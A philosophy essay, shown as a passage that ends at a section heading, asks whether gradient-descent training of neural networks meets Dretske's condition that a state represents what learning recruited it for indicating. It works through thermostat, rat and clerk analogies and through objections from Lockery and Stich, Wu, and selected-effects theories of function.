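# Does gradient descent recruit indicators or build them? Dretske's condition on learned representation applied to neural networks

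## Dretske's account of learning, and how a network is trained

Fred Dretske (1932–2013) was an American philosopher of mind and knowledge. He asked how a physical state inside an animal, such as a pattern of neural firing, can be about something outside the animal, and how its being about that thing can help explain what the animal does. His answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) relies on learning. An animal has internal states that already carry information about its surroundings. Learning gives some of those states control over the animal's movements because of the information they carry. From then on, Dretske held, those states represent what they previously only carried information about.

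Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image classifiers, also learn and have internal states that vary with the things in their input. Engineers usually train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all of a network's adjustable numbers to reduce its errors. The same changes affect both what an internal state responds to and what the rest of the network does with it. Whether a state with this history meets Dretske's condition depends on what the condition requires and on what happens inside networks during training.

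### Indicating and representing

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) uses tree rings to introduce what Dretske calls indication, or natural information. If a tree's fifth ring is much wider than the others, the tree grew more vigorously in its fifth year than in any other. The ring's width depends on the year's growth, so the ring indicates the growth. In a dry region, the same wide ring may also indicate unusually heavy rain that year. One state can indicate many things at once, and nothing in the wood singles out one of them as what the ring is about.

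Nobody has to look at the ring for any of this to hold. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, insists that information was in the world before there were minds to make use of it. He also gives it an exact definition. A signal r carries the information that some object s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. So a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1.

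Dretske sets this severe standard partly because information should survive being relayed. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. Suppose a probability of 0.91 were enough at each link. The probability across both links could then fall to about 0.83 (0.91 × 0.91), too low for C to carry the information that A, even though each link met the threshold. To make the standard possible to meet, Dretske holds certain background conditions fixed, such as the soundness of the gauge's spring. He also requires a real dependence, so two telephones that ring together by coincidence carry no information about each other.

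The dependence can be local, though. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door if only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts Dretske's example of how this could change. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them, a ring would no longer indicate that somebody is at the door.

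Suppose damp gets into the wiring and the bell rings with nobody outside. By the definition, this ring does not carry the information that someone pressed the button, because nobody did. Dretske writes that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. On this view, the bell has failed to indicate rather than indicated wrongly.

Feser (2010), summarising Dretske, explains why a doorbell that rings when nobody has pressed the button counts as a false alarm. People fit doorbells in order to know when somebody presses the button. That gives the bell a function, and a thing with a function can fail to perform it. If C indicates F, in the strict sense, then F is the case whenever C occurs. If C represents F, C can occur when F is not the case, and C then misrepresents. Indication alone leaves no room for this error, so Dretske adds the requirement that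 C have the function of indicating F.

How strictly to take "indicates" is disputed. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes the problem as a dilemma. If an indicator must correlate perfectly with its condition during learning, it is fairly clear what it comes to represent, but errors can begin only once learning is over and the animal is somewhere else. Real learners make mistakes throughout learning. If the correlation may be imperfect, errors during learning are possible, but any state will correlate imperfectly with many overlapping things, and it is harder to say which of them it represents. A neural network's internal states almost never correlate perfectly with anything interesting, so the only useful sense for networks is the looser one, in which an indicator is a state that reliably co-varies with some condition.

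A further difficulty is that doorbells and thermostats get their functions from people. An engineer wires a thermostat's bimetallic strip to the furnace because the strip bends with the temperature, and the engineer's purpose gives the strip the function of indicating temperature. Dretske could not use purposes of that kind to explain minds without assuming what he wanted to explain. He needed a process that gives things such functions without an engineer, and he found one in conditioning.

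### The rat in the Skinner box

A Skinner box is a cage with a lever, a lamp and a food dispenser. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes a simple way to wire one. The experimenter closes a switch, which turns on the lamp and closes a second switch that connects the lever to the dispenser. Pressing the lever therefore delivers food only while the lamp is on.

In Dretske's notation, F is the condition in the world (here, the lamp being on), C is an internal state of the rat, and M is the movement (here, pressing the lever).

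On the first day, the rat can already see. Some state C occurs in its visual system when the lamp is on but not when it is off, so C indicates F, the lamp being on. As Lockery and Stich point out, the rat probably has many states that indicate this. None of them makes the rat press the lever yet.

Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the lamp is on, and food drops out. When it presses with the lamp off, it gets nothing. As this goes on, C gradually comes to cause M, so the rat presses when the lamp comes on.

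C, rather than some state that indicates the smell of the bedding, came to control the lever-pressing because the food depended on the lamp and C correlated with the lamp. If the food had been unconnected to the lamp, C would not have come to control the paw.

This answers a different question from "why did the rat press just now?" The rat pressed just now because the lamp came on, which caused C, which caused M. Dretske calls the lamp the triggering cause. The other question is why the rat is built so that C leads to pressing rather than to grooming or to nothing. The answer is a structuring cause. Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference with a friend's garage door that opens on hot afternoons. Heat bends a strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the motor runs. Someone who knows all this can still ask why the thermostat is connected to the garage door, which is perhaps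 to let the dog out in warm weather. Dretske uses meaning to answer this second kind of question, because he holds that what C indicates is part of the reason C is connected to M.

His own statement of the idea is on page 84 of *Explaining Behavior*, in a passage that Lockery and Stich quote. Once C is "recruited as a cause of M because of what it indicates about F", he writes, "C acquires, thereby, the function of indicating F". Recruitment here means learning's giving an internal state control over an output that it did not control before. The recruitment condition is then:

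**C represents F only if learning recruited C to cause M because C indicated F.**

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, reads Dretske as also holding the converse, that recruitment of this kind is enough for representation. The "only if" half is the one that could exclude features of neural networks. A feature might indicate F very well and drive the output, yet fail to represent F because it came to drive the output in some way other than this kind of recruitment.

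Once C has the function of indicating that the lamp is on, the rat can make a mistake. For example, a stray reflection might trigger C while the lamp is off, and the rat would press. The same reflection would have triggered C on the first day, but on Dretske's account that would not have been an error, because C did not yet have a function.

It is harder to settle exactly what C represents. Stich notes that C also indicates that the first switch is closed, that the laboratory has electricity, and that pressing will now produce food. Dretske replies that C represents only the condition whose indication explains C's control of M. Lockery and Stich doubt that this rule selects the right condition. They use Dretske's own example of a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, most of which taste foul, and that also avoids the harmless viceroys that look like them. The bird learned only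 from the foul monarchs, so by Dretske's rule C should represent foul monarchs. Yet every monarch and every viceroy sets off C in the same way, and if C represents whatever sets it off, the bird never makes a mistake. This objection is serious, and it also applies to networks, whose internal states correlate with many things at once. But it concerns which F a state represents, while gradient descent raises a problem about whether the state has been recruited for indicating anything.

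In the rat, C first indicates F, then gains control of M, and with that control acquires its function. Ludwig objects that if C has its function only once it already causes M, the function cannot explain why C causes M. On his view, C causes M because C indicated F earlier. Whether or not this objection damages Dretske's larger project, it shows how heavily the account relies on what C was already doing before it gained control of M.

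### How gradient descent trains a network

Suppose a camera in the same box feeds its picture to a small neural network, which should output 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The network receives the brightness of each pixel as a number. Between its input and output are units. Each unit multiplies each pixel's brightness by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is called the unit's activation. The network's final output is a weighted sum of the activations.

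Only training changes a network's weights, while its activations change with every picture. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with the difference between a judgment a person is making and a belief the person keeps while asleep. A network would encode the judgment in its activations and the belief in its weights. Large networks have many layers of units and include other operations, but they too consist of persistent weights and temporary activations.

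For example, suppose a unit is connected to two pixels. One pixel is on the lamp and has brightness 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The other is on the wall and always has brightness 0.5. The unit's weights are 0.2 for the lamp pixel and −0.1 for the wall pixel. With the lamp on, its activation is 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. With the lamp off, the total is −0.05, so the activation is 0. If the weight from this unit to the output is 0.4, and no other unit contributes, the network outputs 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 when the lamp is on, instead of the correct value of 1.

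The error is a single number for how bad that is. A common choice is the square of the gap, here 0.94² or about 0.884. (For a language model, which puts out a probability for every possible next word, the error is larger the less probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.)

Now raise the output weight slightly, from 0.4 to 0.41. The output rises to 0.0615 and the error falls to about 0.881. So the error drops by roughly 0.28 for each unit of increase in that weight, at least for small increases. Every weight in the network has a slope of this kind, and the full list of slopes is the gradient. Nobody finds it by nudging weights one at a time; an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error and computes all the slopes together. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

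new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

With a step size of 0.1, the output weight goes from 0.4 to about 0.428. The lamp weight and the wall weight change in the same step. The procedure then repeats with another picture or batch of pictures, many thousands of times for large networks.

Engineers start training from small random weights. If all the weights started out identical, units with identical connections would get identical corrections and stay copies of one another throughout training.

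A feature is a unit, or a direction in the network's activations, whose value varies with some property of the input. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of several units' activations. Directions are included because networks often spread a piece of information over many units, so that no single unit varies neatly with it. A feature's readout is the set of later weights through which the feature affects the output. In the example, the feature is the unit with activation 0.15 or 0, and its readout is the single weight of 0.4.

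| Dretske's term | The rat | The camera network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F, the condition | The lamp is on | The lamp is on in the picture |
| C, the internal state | A state of the visual system | A feature with a high value |
| Link from C to M | The connection that conditioning makes effective | The readout |
| M, the output | Pressing the lever | The number the network puts out |

In a language model, F might be the fact that a sentence has a plural subject, C a feature that takes a high value on such sentences, and M a higher probability for "are" than for "is". M is not a bodily movement, but that seems a small obstacle, because elsewhere on the same page of *Explaining Behavior* Dretske describes beliefs as structures that have gained control over "output", and a network has an output.

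### Testing for information and for use

People who work on AI often call any pattern of activity inside a network a representation. Chalmers objects to this usage and reserves the word for internal states that stand for something. Dretske's account also requires more than activity, and some of its requirements can be tested experimentally.

To find out whether a network's activations carry a piece of information, researchers train a probe. They run a few thousand pictures through the network, record the activations, and label each record "lamp on" or "lamp off". Then they fit a very simple classifier, typically one weighted sum with a cut-off, to most of the records and test it on the rest. If it does much better than chance, the activations carry information about the lamp. The classifier must be simple because a powerful enough one could learn to work out the state of the lamp from almost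 any scrambled version of the picture. Its success would then be weak evidence of how the network had organised its information.

To test whether a network uses a feature, which a probe cannot do, researchers intervene by changing an activation while the network is running and watching the output. They can set a feature to zero, or replace its value with the one it had for a different picture. If the lamp is off, and forcing the feature to its lamp-on value moves the output towards 1, then the output depends on that feature. However, a forced value may never occur in normal running, and the network's response to it may be equally abnormal. Probing and intervening are much like what neuroscientists do when they record from a rat's neuron and when they stimulate it.

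The two tests can disagree. A probe may find the lamp in activations that have no effect on the output, in which case those activations are like a tree ring, carrying information that nothing uses. Even when both tests succeed, the recruitment condition remains open, because the word "because" in it makes it a condition on how the feature came to control the output. A finished network is poor evidence about that, so researchers have to examine checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, or intervene in the training itself.

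### The apparent conflict

The rat already had a working lamp detector, C, when it entered the box. A neuroscientist could have found C before the rat had earned any food, and training only had to connect C to the paw. Dretske's word "recruited" fits this well, because only something that already exists can be recruited.

A network at the start of training has random weights, and nobody has given it a lamp detector or a cat detector. Gradient descent has to produce both the feature and its readout. It changes them in the same steps, and the change in each depends on the current value of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, in another context, that a process can select states for indicating something only if some of those states already indicate it. If the indicator does not exist until training has built it, it is hard to see what training could have recruited.

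A feature with random weights can still be informative. The unit in the example could easily have got its weights of 0.2 and −0.1 from a random draw, and before any training it gave 0.15 with the lamp on and 0 with the lamp off. A random unit can be an adequate detector for a lamp that always sits on the same pixel, but it is nearly useless for detecting a cat, which may appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and in any posture. By the time a network has a feature that tracks cats well, that feature may have been affecting the output for thousands of training steps, and this effect is part of what made it track cats.

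## What "recruited because it indicates" requires

A feature that affected the output before it tracked cats well probably fails Dretske's condition if the condition is about the order of events. It may pass if the condition is about what explains the feature's control over the output.

The word "because" in the recruitment condition can be read in at least three ways. On the priority reading, C must indicate F before it has any control over M. On the contrastive reading, C's indicating F must explain why C gained control rather than another available state. On the counterfactual reading, C would not have gained or kept control had it not indicated F. The rat in the Skinner box meets all three conditions, so it doesn't help us tell the readings apart. Thermostats are more useful because we can easily imagine different ways of making one.

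### Two thermostats

A thermostat's strip bends because it is two metals bonded together, commonly brass and steel, and brass expands more than steel when it warms.

Suppose an engineer has a drawer of metal strips, most of them plain steel. She warms them one at a time until she finds one that bends, then wires this "found strip" to the furnace.

Suppose instead that she has no such drawer, only a steel strip with a thin, patchy coat of brass, which hardly bends as the temperature changes. I'll call this the made strip. She wires it to the furnace straight away, and the furnace goes on and off more or less at random. For a week she adds a little brass, moves the contact a little, and waits to see whether the room is more comfortable. She never tests the strip by itself. By the end of the week she has a thermostat as good as the other one, and nobody could tell the two apart by taking them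 to pieces.

On the priority reading, the found strip passes because it bent with the temperature in the drawer, before it controlled anything. The made strip fails because it was switching the furnace from the first day, when its bend carried almost no information about the temperature.

One could soften the priority reading by applying it step by step. For example, by Wednesday morning the strip bends a little with the temperature, which makes it worth moving the contact closer that afternoon. The bend came before the extra control, so the made strip passes this softer test, at least for the steps at which the engineer adjusted the switch. But this test is much weaker than requiring that C indicate F before it has any control.

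On the contrastive reading, the found strip passes because it bent and the plain steel strips did not. The rivals in the comparison must be states that do not indicate F, or that indicate it less well. If the drawer had held two good strips and the engineer had taken the nearer one, temperature would have had nothing to do with her choice between them. Likewise, C's indicating the lamp can explain why C was recruited rather than a state that indicates the smell of the bedding, but not why it was recruited rather than another of the rat's lamp indicators.

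The made strip had no rivals of that kind, because there was only one piece of metal, but it did have rival versions. On any day the engineer could have left it with more or less brass, and she kept the versions that turned the furnace on when the room was cold. Whether the made strip passes depends on whether versions of one state count as "available states". A network has both kinds of rival, because it has many units that start with different random weights, and each training step could have given each unit slightly different weights.

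Both strips seem to pass on the counterfactual reading. The found strip would have stayed in the drawer if it had not bent, and the engineer would have disconnected the made strip if it had never come to bend. The words "or kept" matter here because the made strip got its first, haphazard control for reasons unrelated to temperature.

However, the counterfactual reading can go wrong in both directions. Suppose the engineer chose the strip she found because it indicated the temperature, but she has an assistant who likes shiny things. If the strip had not bent, she would have gone home, and he would have fitted the same strip for its shine. So the strip would have gained control even if it had not indicated the temperature, even though she actually chose it for indicating the temperature. Now suppose instead that she chose the strip for its golden colour, with no thought of temperature. Without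 the brass, it would neither have bent nor caught her eye. In one sense, then, it would not have gained control had it not indicated the temperature, yet its indicating played no part in her choice.

An example in Dretske's précis helps with cases like this. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The pattern of the knocks carries the information that he has arrived. The knocks also frighten away a fly. Dretske denies that the information frightened the fly, because any knocks about as loud would have done so, whatever their pattern. He holds that information causes something only if the physical properties that carry it do the causing.

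The golden strip was chosen for its colour, although its bend carries the information about temperature. Similarly, a unit in a network might gain influence because its activations are large rather than because they rise and fall with the lamp.

### Which reading Dretske needs

The word "recruited" favours the priority reading, and so does Dretske's example, in which C has no link to the lever-pressing until conditioning creates one. But the example describes only the rat's case, and it doesn't follow that learning must always happen in that order.

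Dretske accounts for C's meaning by appeal to explanation. In a passage from *Explaining Behavior* that Lockery and Stich quote, C acquires "a genuine meaning, at the very moment when" its indicating F "acquires an explanatory relevance". This dates the meaning from when the indicating begins to explain something, and sets no condition on what C did earlier. Dretske also uses explanation to settle which of the many things C indicates it represents. Even the question that a structuring cause answers contains a contrast, since Lockery and Stich put it as why C is connected to M "rather than to M'", some other movement.

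The contrastive reading is therefore the closest to what Dretske needs, and the counterfactual reading is mainly useful as a test for it. We can test whether the bend explains the engineer's choice by removing it and seeing whether her choice changes, as long as nobody like the shine-loving assistant is waiting to interfere.

A small part of the priority reading is correct, because causes come before their effects, so nothing that C indicates later can explain control it already has. But Ludwig traces C's control to earlier indicating that happened while C was coming to cause M, and a state can indicate F during that period without having done so before it began. Ludwig also notices that the word "recruited" already hints at an explanation, and he replaces it in Dretske's formula with "came to cause". With that wording, only "because" expresses the explanation, and the formula no longer suggests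 that a candidate was already available to be recruited.

### The 1981 account, and sensors that evolution built

Dretske's earlier account had no such candidate. In the précis of his 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, he describes how a child learns what a bird is. Adults show the child birds and other things, and give it feedback. When this works, he writes, "we have created something in the child's head" that responds to the information that a thing is a bird. He adds that how this happens is a miracle as far as he is concerned. On this account, a structure is about the kind of information it was "developed to carry". If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has set off a structure that developed through learning to carry information about birds, so the child has misrepresented the aeroplane as a bird.

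This is much more like the made strip. It is also a fair outline of how engineers train an image classifier, with examples, counterexamples and correction.

Dretske thinks that the senses deliver far more information than anyone uses. He says that someone who glances round a well-lit room with 28 people in it takes in the information that there are 28, but does not come to believe it, having had no time to count. Learning builds a new structure that picks out one piece of this information and discards the rest. Similarly, the pixels of a photograph carry the information that it shows a cat before any training, but the untrained network lacks a feature that responds to cats of any size and colour, wherever they are in the picture.

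The précis also gives a test for what learning has built. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample used to teach a child the concept of water also carries the information that oxygen atoms are present. To show that the child has not learned to respond to oxygen, Dretske suggests testing the child with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The child has acquired the concept of water if the properties that carry the information about water are the ones that cause the response. This is the same test as with the knocks, and a child can pass it whether or not the child already had a water detector before the lessons.

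Dretske's earlier account allows learning to build a representational structure, but it does not automatically follow that his 1988 account does too. The earlier account fixes what a structure is about mainly by what it responds to. The 1988 account, which Ludwig describes as building on the earlier one and modifying it, adds that C's indicating F must explain C's control over behaviour. A structure created by lessons could satisfy the earlier account and fail the later one if it gained control for some other reason. However, the added requirement does not rule out learning that builds C while giving it control over behaviour.

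Evolution, too, can build a sensor and connect it to behaviour in the same process. Certain bacteria in northern seas have a sensory system, the magnetosome, that steers them towards magnetic north. This takes them into deeper water, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is deadly to them. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, recounts Dretske's discussion of them in "Misrepresentation". If someone holds a magnet nearby, the bacterium can follow it up to the surface and die. It is hard to say whether the bacterium has made a mistake. If its sensor has the function of indicating where the oxygen is, the sensor failed, but if the function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, it worked perfectly.

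Dretske's solution requires an animal that can learn. Such an animal can keep acquiring new signs of dangerous water, so its internal state can't be about a fixed list of signs. The danger they all indicate stays the same. Richardson concludes that any living thing with meaningful internal states must be able to learn. On this argument, the bacterium fails to qualify because nobody can determine what its sensor is about, even if the sensor and the steering evolved together. The précis leaves more room for evolution, allowing that people might be born with some of the necessary structures "preformed".

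### New links, strengthened links and a changing C

An electrician connects an ordinary thermostat by adding a wire where there was none. Lockery and Stich call this the *ex nihilo* ("from nothing") model of learning, and observe that nervous systems do not seem to work that way. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, and apparently in many other animals, conditioning strengthens connections that already exist, as if the wires were in place but the contacts were weak.

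This would be a problem for Dretske if his account needed the *ex nihilo* model, but Lockery and Stich argue that it does not. It requires only that what C indicates explain the selectivity of learning, or "why this C and not that one". The physical details, such as whether C grows a new connection or strengthens an old one, don't matter.

The argument also counts against the priority reading. A weak connection from C to M may have existed before training, and perhaps it grew in the embryo, before the eye was working. In that case, C had a slight influence on M before C indicated anything. If this meant that the animal had no representation, representation would depend on an accident of development unrelated to what the animal learned.

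Lockery and Stich defend changes in the link, and their C stays the same. A sensory neuron that responds to touch on one patch of skin keeps responding to touch on that patch. In a network, C changes as well, a case they do not discuss.

There is a reasonable argument for extending their defence to it. They call the physical details immaterial because those details don't affect what explains the outcome. If training strengthened C's link to the output because C indicated F, it should not matter that training sharpened C in the meantime.

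The argument against the extension is that none of the sea slug neuron's indicating comes from the learning, so its indicating can explain everything that follows. A network's feature might agree with F on 55% of pictures at the start of training and on 95% at the end. The initial 55% agreement can help explain why the readout first grew. The later gain of 40 percentage points cannot, because it had not happened yet, and it happened partly because the feature was already affecting the output.

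Suppose a firm gives a clerk its Brazilian account because she speaks a little Portuguese. She improves by talking to the clients, so the firm gives her more of them, and she improves further. Her Portuguese and her job explain each other without circularity, because each improvement comes before the extra work it explains. Now suppose instead that the firm assigned accounts by lot, and she got Brazil without knowing any Portuguese. Her Portuguese cannot explain why she got the account, but it may well explain why she still has it two years later, when colleagues who didn't learn their clients' languages have lost theirs.

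Networks start out more like the firm that draws lots, because their first readouts are random. If a feature began with almost no information about F, the extended defence has to rest on how the feature kept and increased its control. Anyone who thinks recruitment means getting the job in the first place will reject this. But Dretske's structuring question is why the animal is wired so that C causes M, and the reasons for keeping a connection bear on that as much as the reasons for first making it.

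### Weak indicators

Saying that a feature indicates a cat with 55% probability assumes that indication comes in degrees, but on Dretske's strict definition it does not. Early in training, a network is unlikely to have any feature whose activation makes the probability of a cat exactly 1, and few features meet that standard even after training. If recruitment required strict indication, gradient descent would have almost nothing to recruit.

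Dretske's allowance for fixed background conditions helps little here, because it sets aside breakdowns such as a slack spring. But an early feature makes mistakes on ordinary training images while the network is working normally.

Every such unit perfectly indicates some condition on its own inputs. The unit with weights of 0.2 and −0.1, for example, is active exactly when 0.2 times the lamp pixel's brightness minus 0.1 times the wall pixel's is greater than zero. But if the unit represented that condition, it could never be wrong.

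A graded notion would measure how much C reduces uncertainty about F. The usual measure is mutual information,

I(C; F) = H(F) − H(F | C),

where H(F) is the uncertainty about F beforehand, in bits, and H(F | C) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows C. Suppose the lamp is on in half the pictures, and a feature that is simply high or low matches it 55% of the time, whether the lamp is on or off. The mutual information is then about 0.007 bits out of a possible 1. At 95% it is about 0.71 bits, and at 50% it is zero.

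Dretske knew of measures like this and did not think they could specify what a signal is about. They are averages, and he remarks that there is no meaningful average of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married.

Dretske has other arguments against a threshold below 1, besides the one about relayed information. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that it is both, because the probability of both might be only 0.82. Someone who draws a ball blind from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say that the person has the information that it is.

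These are good arguments about knowledge, but recruitment is about why learning strengthened one link more than another, and a partial correlation can explain that. Lockery and Stich consider a rat that gets food for only some of the presses it makes while a lamp is on, and they assume that the rat still learns about the lamp.

The strict notion is also hard to apply in nature. Stich imagines butterfly-eating birds that live all across a state. Monarchs live everywhere in the state, but their harmless mimics, viceroys, are common only at one end and become rarer towards the other. The bird's internal state C indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where there are many. Stich can find no principled point in between at which what C indicates changes. A graded notion requires no such point, because C carries more information about monarchs as viceroys become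 rarer. But this solves only part of Stich's problem, because it is still unclear what C *represents* in the middle of the state.

It also raises another difficulty, because learning does not reward information as such. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) examines Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining concepts of reliable correlation with concepts of adaptation and biological function. He argues that the attempt fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

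The internal state that correlates best with a condition may not be the most useful one. Suppose 1,000 shadows pass over a rabbit, and 10 of them belong to hawks. One of the rabbit's internal states responds to 5 of the hawks and to nothing else. A second state responds to all 10 hawks and to 190 harmless birds. The probability of a hawk is 1 given the first state, which makes it a perfect indicator by Dretske's definition, but only 0.05 given the second. Suppose also that missing a hawk does the rabbit 100 units of harm and running for nothing does 1. Relying on the first state then leads to 500 units of harm, and relying on the second leads to 190. Learning that served the rabbit would therefore connect the second state to its legs.

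Gradient descent can do the same, since it lowers whatever measure of error the engineers chose, and some measures penalise misses far more than false alarms. The recruitment condition can still be met. The jumpy state's correlation with hawks still explains its success, because a state that responded to 200 shadows at random would have caught only about 2 of the 10 hawks. But "because C indicates F" must then mean that C correlated with F in a way that reduced the total penalty for errors, not that C was the best indicator available.

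### What makes it the same C

Dretske's C is a type of state that recurs, so something has to settle which later states belong to the type. This is easy for the clerk, who is the same person throughout, and for the made strip, which is built on the same piece of steel. It is difficult in a network because the weights keep changing. If C is whatever responds to pictures in exactly one way, it may not last beyond a single training step, and then it can't gain control over the course of thousands of steps.

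C could be a particular unit, say unit 37, regardless of what it responds to at a given time. That makes C easy to track during training. But unit 37 might respond to lamps early in training and to windows later, and many features are directions spread over several units, so no single unit corresponds to them.

Alternatively, C could be whichever feature tracks the lamp best at the time. C could then be different units at different points in training, and an account of how C gained control would combine the histories of those units. Similarly, a firm could report that its best Portuguese speaker was promoted every year, when it was a different person each time.

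Descent from an earlier feature is a better criterion. A feature at one checkpoint is the same C as a feature at the previous checkpoint if it developed from that feature by small changes. Researchers can look for this by showing both versions of the network the same pictures and correlating the two sets of activations. However, small changes add up. If the two sets are treated as directions, a correlation of 0.99 means they are about 8 degrees apart. If the feature turned another 8 degrees the same way at every checkpoint, then after eleven checkpoints it would have turned almost 90 degrees, and its activations would be almost uncorrelated with the original ones.

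So it is not enough for C to descend from an earlier indicator. If C tracked lamps while it was gaining control and now tracks windows, having once indicated lamps does not make it represent windows. The recruitment condition requires that earlier versions of C already carried some information about the same F, and gained or kept control because of it. This is hard for a cat feature to meet, because at the start of training its ancestor may have carried no more information about cats than hundreds of other units that ended up doing something else.

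### Wu's objection

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system first comes to have representations. Wu argues that the main theories of mind cannot explain this, because each at some point assumes a system that is already organised to represent. Wu credits Dretske with the most sustained attempt to explain how representation arises from information, but argues that his account has a problem at the learning step, because a system must already have the right causal and functional architecture to acquire the function of responding to an indicator.

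Dretske accepted a standard much like Wu's. The course notes *Robot Intentionality III* reproduce a passage from his essay "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works", in which he compares understanding the mind to having a recipe for it. Just as a recipe for cake cannot list cake as an ingredient, a recipe for thought has to start from parts that do not already think.

Wu objects to theories that assume part of what they set out to explain, but not to theories that merely leave something unexplained. Dretske's account of the rat probably doesn't make the assumption Wu objects to. The rat needs connections between nerve cells and a process that strengthens some of them when food arrives. Neither represents anything on Dretske's account, so he can assume both without circularity.

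Wu also argues against teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what states represent by their biological functions. These theories apply to a state only if later parts of the system already use it for guidance, and Wu thinks this organised use is what needs explaining. The same argument against Dretske would be that something in the rat must already be set up to use C for guidance.

An untrained network's readouts are random numbers, so later layers respond to a feature's value, but in no organised way. If training turns a random feature and a random readout into a lamp detector and a correct response to lamps, the organised use arrives together with the indicator, so it need not be assumed at the start. The joint shaping that causes trouble for the priority reading therefore helps answer this argument.

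The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. For Wu, a system has the relevant kind of representation only if it operates on its states according to what they are about and its errors count as errors within its own organisation, not just for an observer. Dretske requires only that C have the function of indicating F, and C can fail at that whether or not anything in the rat registers the failure. Wu accepts that learning can produce states that encode statistical regularities without any earlier representations to build on, but leaves open whether such states ever amount to more. Someone who sided with Wu could therefore agree that a feature fully met Dretske's condition and still deny that it was a representation of the kind Wu wants explained.

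## Whether gradient descent can give a feature a function

Dretske holds that when learning recruits C for indicating F, C acquires the function of indicating F and can then fail to perform it. Training can do the same for a feature only if it is the kind of process that gives things functions. Philosophers of biology have worked for decades on the closely related question of how hearts and eyes have functions that no designer gave them. A common answer is that these functions come from natural selection, but gradient descent is not obviously a form of selection.

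### Functions and competing variants

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the noise made no difference, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. According to this view, the selected effects theory, a thing's function is roughly whatever selection favoured it for doing. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, defend the theory partly because it explains malfunction. A heart that has stopped can't pump, but pumping is still its function because function depends on history. If a feature had a function of this kind, it could misrepresent the lamp.

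The theory seems to need competing variants. Selection can have favoured strong hearts only if there were weak ones for them to replace. But differences in survival aren't enough. Kingsbury, whose objection Garson and Papineau discuss, imagines rocks on a beach. The soft ones wear away and the hard ones last, yet nobody thinks hardness is a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that selection takes place in a population whose members affect one another's chances, and one rock's erosion doesn't affect how fast another erodes.

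Gradient descent appears to have no population to select from. The engineer trains one network, and backpropagation computes which small change to each weight would lower the error. In the camera network, a single step moved the output weight from 0.4 to about 0.428. That step did not select the network over another with a weight of 0.38, because there was no other network.

### Calculating an improvement and selecting one

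The argument against calling this selection is that selection depends on effects a thing has actually had. When training set the weight to 0.428, the network had not yet classified any pictures with that value, so no effect of that value can explain why the weight has it.

Suppose the engineer who made the thermostat strip had used physics to calculate how much brass to add, instead of adding a little and waiting to see whether the room was more comfortable. It would be natural to say that she designed the improved strip rather than selected it, and her purposes would then give the strip its function. But backpropagation has no purposes, so if it neither selects nor designs, the features it produces may have no functions.

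One reply is that trial and error would have given the same result. Suppose someone made two copies of the camera network with slightly different output weights and showed both copies the picture with the lamp on. The difference between their errors, divided by the difference between their weights, would very nearly equal the slope that backpropagation finds.

The same trick works for all the weights together. Make many copies of the network and change every weight in each copy by a small random amount. For small changes, the change in a copy's error is about

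slope₁ × change₁ + slope₂ × change₂ + …

We can multiply this by the change in one weight and average over the copies. If the random changes are independent and average zero, the terms for the other weights cancel out, leaving that weight's slope multiplied by the average of its squared change. So a breeder of networks who favoured changes in proportion to how much they helped would, on average, move in the direction of gradient descent. Backpropagation computes this direction without building the copies.

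The selected effects theory bases functions on history, and different histories can produce the same result, which weakens this reply. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, imagines an earthquake in an engineer's workshop that throws together a working machine by chance. The machine behaves just like one with a normal history, but Shea denies that it has any functions until it has interacted with its surroundings for a while. Someone who accepts this cannot argue that gradient descent must count as selection on the grounds that selection would have produced the same weights.

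A better reply starts from how the slope is calculated. For the output weight it is

2 × (output − correct value) × activation = 2 × (0.06 − 1) × 0.15 = −0.282.

The 0.06 and the 0.15 both come from what happened when this picture went through the network. If the unit had been silent, the slope would have been zero and the weight would have stayed at 0.4. So the unit pushed the output slightly towards 1 while the lamp was on, and training strengthened its connection as a result. Nobody had tried out the stronger connection beforehand, but the same is true of the rat. When it presses the lever and food arrives, a connection in its brain becomes stronger than it has ever been.

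But the rat's connection grows after a success, whereas the network's grew after a near-total failure, since its output was 0.06 and should have been 1. If the output had been exactly 1, the slopes would all have been zero and gradient descent would have changed nothing. Animal learning may be less different than this suggests. According to a widely accepted hypothesis that Garson and Papineau describe, the brain chemical dopamine strengthens connections after unexpected rewards. A rat that fully expects its food would then learn little from getting it.

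### Garson and Papineau: keeping one connection rather than another

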